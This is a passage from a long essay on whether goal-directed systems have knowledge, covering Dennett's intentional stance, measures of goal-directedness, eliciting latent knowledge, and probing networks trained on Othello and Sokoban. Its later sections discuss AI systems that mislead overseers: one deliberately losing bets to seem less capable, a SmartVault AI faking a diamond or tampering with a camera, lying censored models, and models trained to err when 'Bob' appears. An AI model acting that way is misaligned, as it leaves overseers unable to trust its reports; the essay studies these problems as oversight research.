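| Firm but false conviction | 30 | 27 |

Of the burglars who know, 90% search all night, compared with 60% of all those with a true belief. Williamson is therefore right that knowledge explains the search better than true belief does. But if we count those who know as firmly convinced too, firm conviction is a better explanation than knowledge by Williamson's own standard. Of the firmly convinced burglars, 90% also search all night, and conviction is more general because only 20% of the burglars without it do so, compared with 55% of those who don't know.

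He can reply that the table includes too many stubborn, mistaken burglars. A real burglar who is wrong is likely to find signs of his mistake, such as an empty jewel case, while one who knows is likely to find signs that he is right. Someone who could learn only one thing about a burglar before he went in might well prefer to learn whether he knew. But this advantage disappears if we can follow the burglar's beliefs through the night. Drayson also mentions Molyneux's objection that leaving knowledge out of an explanation may gain us something that makes up for any loss.

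Williamson's claim that knowledge is unanalysable does not bear directly on the universal view that every effective system has knowledge. Someone could accept his whole theory and still hold that thermostats know nothing because they have no mental states.

The example is also about why the burglar kept searching, but for a goal-directed system we usually want to know why it succeeded. Conviction might explain why he stays until dawn, but it can't explain why he finds a diamond.

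### Knowledge as a natural kind

Hilary Kornblith uses knowledge to explain success of this sort. He thinks philosophers should study knowledge itself, as chemists study gold, and pay less attention to our concept of it. In *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002), he accepts that this approach makes sense only if the things we call knowledge have some theoretical unity. If they had no more in common than ships, shoes and sealing wax, there would be no such thing as knowledge. This requirement is close to the test that temperature passes and baldness fails.

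His evidence comes from the study of animal behaviour. He argues that biologists who say that animals know things are giving genuine causal explanations. *The Epistemological Significance of Reflective Access* (Hanson, 2010) describes one of his examples, in which ravens work in pairs to rob ospreys. One raven distracts the osprey while the other takes the eggs. The first raven may move differently each time, so a description of its wing and leg movements would not show what these occasions have in common. We have to say that it is distracting the osprey, which implies that it has aims and beliefs.

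But Kornblith thinks we can explain what one animal does on one occasion without mentioning knowledge. A plover conspicuously leaves its nest because it wants to protect its eggs and believes that a predator is near, and it would do the same if the belief were false. Knowledge becomes relevant when we ask why plovers have this ability. They have it because plovers that could reliably detect predators kept more eggs. The abstract of *Knowledge as Natural Phenomenon* (2002) summarises this account, on which knowledge is reliably produced true belief.

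Kornblith calls knowledge a *natural kind*, a grouping that exists in nature whether or not people recognise it. He follows Richard Boyd, who held that members of a natural kind share a cluster of properties that tend to support each other. Tigers usually have stripes, four legs and sharp teeth, which help them survive and breed more tigers like themselves. No single property is essential, since a tiger that loses a leg is still a tiger. Such a kind can have unclear boundaries and still be useful to science. Reliability also has degrees, so knowledge as Kornblith understands it can be both graded and fundamental to explanation. But knowledge isn't universal on his view. He thinks we can explain how plants respond to their surroundings without mentioning beliefs, and the same presumably applies to thermostats.

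Hanson objects that we could equally well say that a species succeeds because its members consistently form true beliefs. If knowledge just is reliably produced true belief, this is the same explanation in different words. A reviewer of Kornblith's selected papers, *A Naturalistic Epistemology*, raised the more serious problem that anyone who looks for knowledge in nature will find too many candidates. Reliably produced true belief is only one of them, and observing animals may not show which one should be called knowledge.

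Success also may not require reliably true beliefs. Suppose that a plover loses one unit of feeding whenever it makes a distraction display, that the display always saves the eggs if a fox is near, and that the eggs are worth 50 units. Displaying is then better on average whenever the chance of a fox is above 2%. A bird that responds to every shadow with a 5% chance of being a fox will be wrong 19 times in 20, but will still do better than a bird that waits until it is sure. This successful plover's beliefs are mostly false if each display expresses the belief that a fox is near, but all true if it expresses the belief that there *might* be a fox. The plover's movements are the same either way, so it is hard to say which belief it has without choosing how to interpret them.

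### What the observer chooses

Virgo and colleagues, who proved the regulator theorem, are explicit about such choices. In their conclusion, Virgo and colleagues say that anyone who interprets a system as a regulator must decide three things:

- which part of the world to treat as the agent, and where its boundary lies
- what the agent is trying to do
- how it is achieving this

In the theorem, the boundary separates the regulator's state from the environment's, the good set represents the goal, and the regulating set represents how the system achieves it. The goal might come from a designer's specification for a robot or from a biologist's hypothesis about how an organism evolved. Virgo and colleagues doubt that any of the three is an inherent property of the system, but they say the choices aren't arbitrary, because the patterns in a system's behaviour that make an interpretation possible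 are real.

They took this combination from Daniel Dennett. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) summarises his three ways to predict what something will do. From the *physical stance*, you apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the *design stance*, you assume that it will work as its designer intended, as most people do with a computer. From the *intentional stance*, you treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. On Dennett's view, any system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted from the intentional stance really has beliefs.

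Dennett imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything we do from physics, without needing to treat us as believers. He argued that they would still be missing a pattern in the events they predicted. Suppose a woman answers the telephone and tells her husband to pick up a bottle of wine on the way home. A human listener can predict that a car will soon arrive with a man and a bottle in it. A Martian could make the same prediction only by calculating the paths of an enormous number of particles, and would be astonished that the human didn't have to. The human used the pattern, which was there whether or not the Martian noticed it.

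Thermostats only just count as believers on this view. As jbkjr explains, an ordinary thermostat is so loosely connected to temperature that you could attach the same mechanism to a water tank and say it now had beliefs about the water level. If you give it several ways to detect temperature, and then eyes, it will suit fewer other jobs, and its states will fit only a particular kind of environment. Dennett sees no particular point in this series at which the device starts to represent the world. This supports the graded view's claim that knowledge comes in degrees, but not its claim that some effective systems have none.

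### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett explained what makes a pattern real. He printed a rectangle of 900 dots that formed a row of black squares with white gaps between them, and then versions of it with more and more dots changed at random. You could describe any of these versions by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. You could also describe the squares, which takes very little, and then list the dots that don't fit. If a fraction p of the dots has changed, the list of exceptions takes about

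900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits

Dennett's criterion is that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Specifying which dots have changed in the pattern of squares takes about 73 bits if 1% have changed, 422 bits for 10%, and 730 bits for 25%. At 50% it takes 900 bits, as many as the complete list, so mentioning the squares saves nothing and the pattern is gone.

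Something can be real in this sense and still come in degrees, since the squares at 25% are faint but still there. It can also have more than one correct interpretation. Dennett imagines two people who see different patterns in the same data, each with its own rate of error. If both could make money by betting on their predictions, he sees no further fact that would make one right and the other wrong.

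By this criterion, calling a thermostat a believer is harmless but barely shortens the description of what it does. "It wants the room at 20 and believes it is colder" is no shorter than "it switches on at 20 or below". A navigator makes thousands of small corrections in changing winds and currents, and "she wants to reach the harbour and knows where it is" predicts where most of them will lead. We could measure the degree to which a system has beliefs and goals by how much mentioning them shortens the description of its behaviour.

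The answer also depends on which behaviour we include. Rohin Shah, commenting on jbkjr's essay, asked why the intentional stance should keep predicting a system in new circumstances just because it has done so until now. For example, someone who had seen the clockwork heater only on days when the room was at 20 degrees as it came on could say that it wanted the room at 20 or 21, and would be wrong on the first colder morning. jbkjr replied that we can also require an interpretation to work in new circumstances, but that justifying such an interpretation takes further assumptions about the system's internal workings.

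### Relative to an observer

Dennett's view is compatible with both Chris Leong's claim that knowledge exists only within an interpretative frame and Flint's reply that an alien artefact differs objectively from an ordinary rock. Interpreting the artefact's inscription may require a frame, but which frames make sense of it is a matter of fact. Flint later reviewed jbkjr's essay and praised it for making clear that there is no fact of the matter about whether anything, even oneself, is really an agent.

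A property can be relative to a frame without being up to the observer. An object's speed depends on the frame we choose, but once we have chosen one, its speed in that frame doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and speed is essential to mechanics. If knowledge is like this, it isn't observer-independent, but it may still be fundamental to explanation.

An observer also has less freedom in attributing knowledge than in attributing belief. *Actual Knowledge* argues that when we represent others as knowing something, we represent their minds as related to the actual world, which explains why we can learn from people who know things. If a ship strikes a reef in a channel, an observer who said the pilot knew the channel was clear was wrong, although the pilot may still have believed it.

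### Removing the observer

Virgo and colleagues suggest two ways one might do without the observer. One is to study every possible boundary, goal and way of achieving the goal. The other is to score the interpretations, so that some count as better than others.

The two heaters show what the first approach could achieve. Suppose any temperature from 17 to 22 is now acceptable, and consider every regulating set each heater has. An observer who chose the largest set wouldn't distinguish the heaters, because for both it allows any temperature from 17 to 21 when the heater is on and from 18 to 22 when it is off.

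The two systems do differ in their complete collections of regulating sets. The clockwork heater has five separate cycles, from 17 and 18 degrees up to 21 and 22, and any combination of them is a regulating set, which makes 31. No temperature appears in all of these. The thermostat has 45 regulating sets, and every one includes the heater being on at 20 and off at 21, because the thermostat always ends up in those states. Whichever set an observer chooses, the thermostat therefore counts as considering 20 degrees possible when it is on and 21 degrees possible when it is off. The clockwork heater has no belief that holds under every choice. This difference doesn't depend on which set an observer prefers, and it corresponds to the fact that only the thermostat corrects its errors.

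But this example fixed the boundary and the goal, and the method does much worse when they vary too. If a system's dynamics never take it out of some set of situations, then staying in that set is a goal the system achieves. By this standard, a rock lying in a field achieves the goal of staying there. A complete list of such goals would be objective, but it would include far too many to tell us which systems are goal-directed, so we would have to select from it.

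Scoring is one way to select a frame. Leong suggested looking for the simplest frame in which a system represents certain facts, and later proposed combining the decoder's complexity with points for the facts it recovers. This would favour the artefact over the rock. But somebody has to decide how many points each fact is worth, and Leong expected a fact's importance to vary greatly with the context and the goal. Dennett's two bettors raise the same difficulty, since one may prefer a simple pattern with many exceptions and the other a complicated pattern with few.

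If the pattern and its exceptions are both measured in bits, we don't have to decide how to weigh one against the other. The result still depends on the language used for the description, but this matters less as the data increase. With only a few readings from a thermostat, the choice of language might determine which of two interpretations is simpler. After a thousand voyages, a description of the navigator that mentions the harbour would be shorter in almost any reasonable language. Scoring is therefore likely to work best for systems that most people would already say have knowledge, and worst for the simple devices on which the universal and graded views differ.

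Virgo and colleagues also mention a biological approach, which treats a system's continued existence as its most basic goal. This would determine the good set for a bacterium without relying on an observer. But it would give the wrong goal for a torpedo, and it doesn't settle where the bacterium ends and its surroundings begin.

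## What the answer changes in theories of agency

Theorists define agents in two different ways. Some say an agent has beliefs and preferences and chooses whatever its beliefs imply will best satisfy its preferences, so nothing without beliefs can be an agent. Others look only at where a system tends to end up, whether or not it gets there by knowing anything. These definitions cover much the same systems if the universal view is right, but if the graded view is right, some systems count as agents only under the second definition.

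### Fitting beliefs to choices

A definition in terms of beliefs would be easier to apply if observers could infer beliefs from choices. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that in principle they can. His theorem concerns *acts*, each with an outcome in every possible state of the world. For example, a merchant might choose between getting a prize if her ship arrives by Friday and getting the same prize if one of her tickets wins a hundred-ticket lottery.

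When there are finitely many possible outcomes, Savage's axioms are roughly these:

- The merchant can compare any two acts, however strange, and her preferences never run in a circle.
- If two acts have the same outcome in some states, her choice between them doesn't depend on what that outcome is.
- Her ranking of outcomes doesn't depend on the state in which she gets them.
- Which of two events she would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize.
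- She prefers at least one outcome to another.
- Whenever she prefers one act to another, she can divide the possible states so finely that changing an outcome in any one part wouldn't reverse her preference.

If she satisfies all of these, exactly one assignment of probabilities and one scale of value for outcomes (apart from the choice of its zero and unit) fit her preferences, and she always prefers the act with the higher expected value. Suppose she thinks every ticket is equally likely to win. If she would rather bet on her ship arriving by Friday than on 69 tickets, but would rather bet on 71 tickets than on the ship, her probability that it will arrive by Friday is between 0.69 and 0.71.

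These axioms are demanding. Suppose a crate holds 30 red flares and 60 others, each either green or white, in unknown proportions. Someone might rather bet on red than on green, but rather bet on "green or white" than on "red or white". This violates the second axiom, because the only change in the second pair is that both bets also win if the flare drawn is white. No probability of green fits both choices, since it would have to be below one third for the first and above one third for the second.

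Richens and colleagues say that most current AI systems don't satisfy assumptions as strong as Savage's. They also note that Savage's theorem requires a ranking of every act, whereas a policy reveals only which action the agent most prefers.

Even if an agent satisfies the axioms, the theorem shows only that it behaves as if it had certain beliefs. Richens and colleagues point out that we may be able to fit beliefs and values to a policy that chooses every action at random. For example, a skipper might toss a coin to choose between the inner passage, which gets her to the island three times in ten, and the outer one, which does so twice in ten. An observer could say she wants to reach the island and believes the passages are equally good, since either choice would then be optimal. But this belief is false, and she needed no information about the passages to toss a coin. The observer could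 also say she doesn't care which harbour she reaches, in which case any beliefs about the passages would fit.

Richens and colleagues' own theorem avoids this problem by requiring the agent to succeed in the real world. They also describe a variant that requires the agent to do well only according to its own model. Suppose the skipper thinks the inner passage succeeds six times in ten. In the bets on ten crossings, she will switch from the red flag to the blue one at k = 6 instead of 3, and an observer will infer a success rate of 0.6. That figure accurately reflects her belief but is a poor estimate of the real success rate. At k = 5, she will hoist the red flag and win the bet about one time in twenty. The variant assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't help show that agents must have one.

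### Optimizing systems

The definition of a goal-directed system used so far closely follows Flint's 2020 definition of an *optimizing system*, and neither mentions beliefs. Flint also requires the set of target states to be small compared with the *basin of attraction*, his term for the set of starting points that lead to the target states.

One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting its guess x to make (x² − 2)² smaller. If you overwrite the guess while the program is running, the next steps correct it, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if you did this to a variable they were using. With the step size in Flint's code, the basin includes every guess between 0 and about 15, but if you overwrite the guess with −1, the program finds the negative root instead.

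Another example is a tree in a sealed plot of ground. The target states are those in which the tree is fully grown, and the basin includes a seed, a sapling and even a stump that can sprout a new trunk. Flint argues that the tree can't be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't part of an optimizing system, because nothing brings back a drop that is put outside.

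The definition deliberately leaves out how a system reaches its target. Flint compares a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley with the same ball helped by a robot. The robot can lift the ball over a fence placed across the slope, so the system with the robot withstands more kinds of disturbance. But a ball heavy enough to knock the fence down would also count as withstanding that disturbance, even though nothing in the system detected the fence.

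It also gives little credit to a system that gets everything right in advance. A gunner may need to know the range, the wind and the weight of the shell, but once she has fired, the shell cannot correct for a gust. A torpedo with sonar corrects its course all the way, though whoever launched it may have known much less about where the target was.

*Defining optimization* raises the related difficulty that most definitions would count any system that settles into a stable state as optimizing, while people are usually interested in optimization because it is surprising or impressive. One response is to reserve "agency" for systems that meet a stricter standard. *A Matter of Time* (2026) accepts that a system can correct disturbances and return to the conditions it needs to survive without anticipating anything. It calls such a system goal-directed, but not an agent in the strong sense.

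### When it helps to separate knowledge from goals

If the universal view is right, we can divide every effective optimizing system into what it knows and what it is trying to achieve. A theory of ideal reasoners would then apply to all of them to some degree, and we could ask how far a tree or a thermostat falls short of the ideal. But it is hard to see what treating the ball in the valley this way would add to a description of the slope.

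Flint's essay suggests one test of whether the division is useful, which is whether a tiny physical change can give the system a different target without making it less robust. Changing a few memory cells can make a robot move the ball to another place, and the robot will still handle fences just as well. Without the robot, you would have to reshape the valley to change where the ball ends up. To make a tree grow leaves of another shape, you would have to change the genes in all its cells at once. The robot's skills are therefore separate from its target in a way that the ball's and the tree's are not.

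A count shows why a designer might separate them. Suppose 20 harbours are connected by 30 passages. One autopilot has a list of the next passage to take from each harbour to each destination, and another has a chart of the passages and a method for finding routes. For a single destination, the list needs 19 entries, fewer than the 30 on the chart. For all 20 destinations it needs 380, while the chart and the method stay the same. If a passage silts up, the designer can correct every route on the second autopilot by deleting one line from the chart, but on the first has to find and change each list entry that uses the passage.

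If an autopilot uses the chart, it is informative to say that it knows where the passages run and wants to reach a certain harbour, because we can change either its chart or its destination and predict the result. For an autopilot with a 19-entry list, the same statement adds little. This agrees with the theorems on world models, which also apply only to systems with many possible goals.

If the graded view is right, a theory of agency also has to explain how some systems succeed without knowledge. Sometimes the environment makes success easy even for an ignorant system, as it does for the forager in a rich field. *Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour* (Sourbut, 2022) describes another possibility, in which a creature suited to a particular setting can seem to deliberate without having any machinery for it, because the slow process that produced the creature has already found the right behaviour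 and turned it into a reflex. Assuming that the creature deliberates then gives good predictions in its usual habitat but may give bad ones elsewhere. Even if such a reflex counts as knowledge, a theory of agency would have to distinguish it from knowledge that the creature can apply to a new problem.

Explanations without knowledge need checking too. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell with no nervous system, can find the shortest route between pieces of food in a maze. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, describes how control theorists model it with feedback alone:

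dρᵢ/dt = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β Σⱼ(ρⱼ − ρᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is the density of the mould in tube segment i, and ρᵢ* is a set point related to the available nutrients. The sum covers the neighbouring segments, α is the strength of the feedback, and β is the strength of the flow between segments. The model has no memory beyond the present densities, and Hallgren says it predicts rapid convergence to the best paths.

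But the equation doesn't do this if each set point depends only on the food in its own segment. Suppose that α equals β and that the set point is zero wherever there is no food. Three segments connect two equal food sources, and beside each source is a dead end one segment long. Once the densities stop changing, each dead end has 0.50 times the density at the food, and the middle of the route has only 0.29 times. The mould would be thicker in the dead ends than along the route between the food sources. To get the right answer, the modeller has to choose set points that already reflect the route, or add some other mechanism. Anyone who explains success without knowledge should therefore check that the modeller hasn't put the knowledge into a parameter.

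### Agency without a boundary

Flint wanted a physical definition of knowledge partly to describe agency without first separating an agent from its environment. In the usual picture, an agent sends out actions, and the world can affect its thinking only through the observations it receives. But a real computer is part of the world, and coffee spilled on it can change how it reasons. Optimizing systems suit Flint's aim well because we can say that the whole sealed plot tends towards a full-grown tree without saying which part of it is the agent.

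This is harder to do with knowledge, because knowledge is a relation between a knower and something known. Mutual information requires two variables, Moses's principle requires a component with an internal state, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert begin by separating a system from its environment. Even Flint's challenge begins with someone pointing to a region.

Without a boundary, we can't identify the thermostat from the two-heater example as the knower. Once the thermostat has settled, its heater is on half the time, when the room is at 20 degrees, and off the other half, when it is at 21. The state of the heater therefore carries one bit of information about the temperature. But mutual information is symmetric, so the temperature also carries one bit about the heater, and we can't use this figure to decide which is the knower. Cause and effect don't identify the knower either, because turning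 the heater on warms the room and warming the room turns the heater off.

Changing the target does distinguish them. The room returns to its old temperature if you let in some cold air, but settles a degree higher if you turn the dial up by a degree. This way, an experimenter who knew nothing about thermostats could discover that a small part of the system determines the target, and could then ask what that part knows about the rest.

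A definition of knowledge thus seems to need some boundary, but the tester may be able to find one by experiment instead of assuming it. This won't always work, because no small part of a tree determines its target, and sometimes several boundaries are equally reasonable. For example, a navigator who hasn't memorised the depths on her chart doesn't know them, but the navigator and chart together arguably do.

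### Measuring goal-directedness

Proposed methods for measuring how goal-directed a system is differ in whether they assume that the system itself has a model of the world or only that the observer does. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from Dennett's intentional stance. They take a possible goal and measure how much better one can predict the system's actions by assuming it pursues that goal, more or less competently, than by guessing at random.

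In their example, a mouse stands between two places, one of which has cheese in it. It sees where the cheese is and goes towards it with probability 0.8. For each level of competence, MacDermott and colleagues construct the most random behaviour that achieves that level. The best of these predictions for this mouse also gives "towards the cheese" a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability that it gives to what the mouse does is

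0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

A random guess scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese and one that always runs away from it both have a goal-directedness of 0.69, because the measure reflects how unlikely the mouse's results are to be accidental, whether good or bad.

This measure does not require the mouse to have a model of anything. But the observer must know how the world responds or be able to find out, which takes either a causal model of the situation or a way to try out different policies in it.

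A high score sometimes implies that the mouse has information about where the cheese is. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, a mouse that always goes left finds it half the time and scores zero. To score more, a mouse has to respond to where the cheese is. But if the cheese is always on the left, the mouse that always goes left scores the maximum of 0.69 without sensing anything. By this measure, a system can be as goal-directed as possible and have no information about its surroundings, as the graded view would predict.

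The measure also gives lower scores for easier goals. MacDermott and colleagues tested it on a grid with a cliff along one edge and gradually enlarged the goal area. The best policy's score fell as the area grew, because more policies did well and success became weaker evidence that a policy was aiming for the goal.

The score depends heavily on which variables the observer considers. Any system whose actions are not random gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly those actions. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system and can't be considered objective. They ask whether the mouse wants this cheese or any cheese, and whether it wants to eat the cheese now or just claim it for later. They also imagine two mice that must each predict what the other will do, and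 argue that the calculation quickly becomes intractable. The question about the cheese seems to me the stronger objection, because the mouse's behaviour in one maze may fit several goals equally well, whereas a quantity may be objective even if nobody can compute it.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, objected that earlier measures confuse pursuing a goal with being able to achieve it. They compare what an agent achieves with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

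goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result given its abilities − random result)

In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and could measure each block as often as it liked with an inaccurate ruler. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, so a random tower would average 15. Suppose a model can measure well enough to average 17, but measures carelessly and averages 16.5. Its score is its actual gain over a random tower divided by the gain it was capable of, which is 1.5/2, or 0.75. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025 and found that most fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took fewer measurements than when measuring was their only task.

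A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow. The formula therefore separates goals from abilities, including the ability to find things out, without assuming that the system contains a model of the world. However, the observer must be able to test those abilities in separate tasks, and it isn't clear what those tasks would be for a tree.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through a grid towards a goal square. They tried to decode from its internal activity a map of the grid and the moves it was planning. They could then judge its moves by its own map as well as by the real grid. An agent that walks into a wall because its map shows an opening there may still be pursuing its goal well.

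One of their behavioural tests shows why this could help. They put a key in a grid with no door to unlock, and the model still picked it up in 17% of its runs. Of the moves that took it off the best route, 75% were towards the key. We can't tell from the moves alone whether the model wrongly took the key to be necessary or was drawn to keys, just as we couldn't tell from the skipper's coin whether she was ignorant or indifferent. A decoded map might help us separate these explanations, but the method works only on a system that has something like a map. It can't settle whether every effective system has one, because an examiner who finds no map may have looked for the wrong code.

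## Finding out what a trained system knows

People who look for knowledge inside a machine usually have a practical reason. Flint wrote that if his robot vacuum had unexpectedly built a sophisticated model of human psychology, he might switch it off, even if it never acted on the model. He would worry less if it had only recorded videos of people, even though the videos might contain all the data needed to build such a model. For the same reason, he wanted a definition of knowledge that would include the sunken map.

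duck_master replied that the vacuum can't act on a pile of recordings but can act on a compact working simulation of a person's mind, so telling the two apart is a job for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. In terms of usable information, a simple reader could learn a great deal about the owner's mind from the simulation and very little from the recordings.

### Why asking is not enough

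The owner could ask the vacuum what it knows, or offer it bets. Flint agreed that bets are a good measure of knowledge when they are available. But a system that wants to mislead its owner might lose money on purpose to seem less intelligent than it is, then take advantage of the owner's mistake later. The same trick would defeat the procedure of Richens and colleagues, which infers probabilities from an agent's bets.

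Direct answers from existing systems can be unreliable. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) compares censored language models with an uncensored one, GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 94% for honesty and lied in about 4% of its responses, while Qwen3-32B, a censored model, scored 43% and lied in 37%. Letting Qwen3-32B think before it answered made almost no difference. It also mentioned only 45% of the facts the test looked for, compared with 82% for GPT-4.1 Mini. But we can't infer from these figures how much Qwen3-32B knows, because it may be concealing the facts it omits or may never have learned them.

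*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it is difficult to solve the problem by training systems to answer honestly. In its example, an AI system operates the many devices in the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes what a camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

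Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor in some sense knows when this will happen, because otherwise it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. They consider adding a *reporter*, which shares the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter only on cases where they are confident of the answer, and must hope it answers honestly in the others.

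Two very different reporters could do perfectly in training. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and reports whether they are inside the vault. A *human simulator* instead works out what a person would believe after seeing the video, and reports that.

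If people label all 1,000 training cases correctly, both reporters score 1,000. If they mislabel ten, the human simulator copies their mistakes and still scores 1,000, but the direct translator scores 990. Once the system finds a plan that would fool people, the human simulator will report that the diamond is safe.

ARC, the research centre that published the report, described the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* limited the problem to "straightforward" questions, where the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows that answer. Even so, for every training strategy ARC had thought of, it could describe a case where the model would give bad answers despite knowing the right ones.

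In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved a general result, which they illustrate with an AI weather reporter that sees measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and must also answer questions about sunshine. Its developers have no record of sunshine, so they can judge those answers only from the same measurements. If their judgements happen to be right throughout training, an agent that reports its own best guess may give exactly the same answers as one that reports what the developers would conclude. If somebody later puts a heater beside the thermometer and the agent learns of it, the first kind of agent may report cloud while the second reports sunshine.

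According to the theorem, no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not rule out strategies that depend on what happens inside the agent, which is where Flint wanted to look.

### Policies, probes and interventions

An examiner can learn something about what a system knows from its choices alone. Richens and colleagues point out that their procedure works even when a company keeps a model's internals private, and that it needs no adjustment between agents. They suggest using it on agents that know more about their surroundings than their supervisors do.

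This would run into the original problem in the SmartVault. To learn about the diamond from an agent's bets, we need the agent to treat "the diamond is in the vault" as a goal about the diamond. An agent trained on human judgements might treat it as a goal about what people will see, and its bets would then reveal the chance that the diamond will *look* safe. The procedure can also underestimate what an agent knows when the agent isn't concealing anything, because, as Richens and colleagues note, an agent may have a good model of the world and plan badly with it.

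An examiner with access to a network's internals can use a *probe*, a small program trained to predict some fact from the network's *activations*, the numbers that its units produce as it works. A linear probe scores each possible answer by multiplying each activation by a fixed weight and adding up the results. By this test, a system knows whatever a linear probe can recover, whether or not the system ever uses it. A probe could therefore detect an unused model of psychology in the vacuum, if the owner thought to look for one and had examples to train the probe on.

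*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* tested probes on language models trained to make systematic errors whenever the word "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A model's answers to prompts without "Bob" showed what it knew. Even when "Bob" appeared and the model answered wrongly, linear probes could usually recover the right answer, especially from the network's middle layers.

Probes can also make a system appear to know more than it does. Suppose the vacuum has a clock and uses it only to decide when to recharge. If its owner keeps regular hours, a probe could predict fairly accurately from the clock whether she is asleep, although the vacuum has no notion of sleep. The probe may also learn to work out the answer itself. Richens and colleagues say that because the examiner supplies the correct answers when training the probe, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the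 agent, in the probe or in both together.

An *intervention* tests whether a system uses the information. The examiner alters the system's activations and checks whether its behaviour changes as it would if the system took the facts to be different. If the owner sets the vacuum's clock forward, the vacuum will recharge at a different time but treat her exactly as before, which suggests that it uses the clock to schedule charging and not as information about her.

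*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) explains that such changes must be selective, because damage to unrelated parts of a network would also change its behaviour. For networks that simulate events over time, the paper also requires that a single change start the whole intended sequence of later events, and that the result differ from what happens after no change, a random change or a change aimed at the wrong target.

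Richens and colleagues suspect that this method is circular. If a system always adapts its behaviour correctly when somebody alters its picture of the world, it must already have a causal model, so anyone who assumes that it will adapt has assumed the conclusion. This is a fair objection to arguments that rely on that assumption, but an experimenter can test whether the behaviour changes and may find that it doesn't.

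A more serious limitation for Flint's purposes is that interventions miss idle knowledge. If the vacuum's model of psychology doesn't affect what the vacuum does, altering the model won't either. The owner could test more situations in case the model matters in one of them, but she can't test them all.

### The Othello network

Much of this research grew out of work on the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and others trained a language model on lists of moves without giving it the rules or the structure of the board. There are far too many possible games for a network to memorise. According to *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), which studied the same network, it learned to predict legal moves, whether or not they were good.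 Researchers could decode the state of the board from the network's activations, and many took this as evidence that it had a world model.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that probes gave different results depending on whether the examiners described the board in terms of black and white or reversed the colours according to whose turn it was. A probe may therefore fail only because the examiner has described the facts in the wrong terms.

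Also, even if a probe can read the board from a network, the network may not have a full model of the game. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as ideally a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves structure. For Othello, making a move on the real board and then translating the new board into the network's internal representation would have to give the same result as translating the old board first and then updating the representation inside the network. Wonham's equation required the same of a controller. A probe that reads one position at a time tests only the translation.

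### A plan inside a game-playing network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes and interventions to study a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player walks around an eight-by-eight grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network was *model-free*, meaning its designers had given it no explicit model of the world. Earlier researchers had noticed that networks of this type solve more puzzles when given extra time to compute before moving, which suggested planning but didn't prove it.

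Bush and colleagues guessed that the network kept track, for each square, of the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each had five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. They trained a linear probe to predict each one from the 32 activations at the matching position in the network. Such a probe has only 160 adjustable numbers, so it can do little computation of its own.

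For comparison, they also trained probes on the picture of the board that the network receives, and these did far worse than the probes that read the activations. This comparison comes close to distinguishing a model from a recording, as Flint wanted to do with his vacuum. The board already contains all the facts about the puzzle, so if a simple probe can read the player's future route from the activations but not from the board, the network has computed a route.

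Bush and colleagues then tried to change the network's plans. They designed two types of puzzle, each with a short solution and a longer one, and made 200 of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. One type had two routes the player could walk to the boxes, and the other had two routes for pushing a box to its target. Without intervention, the network chose the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success when the network solved the puzzle by the long route, and repeated the experiment with random patterns of similar strength.

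| Layer changed | Player's route, probe pattern | Player's route, random pattern | Box's route, probe pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

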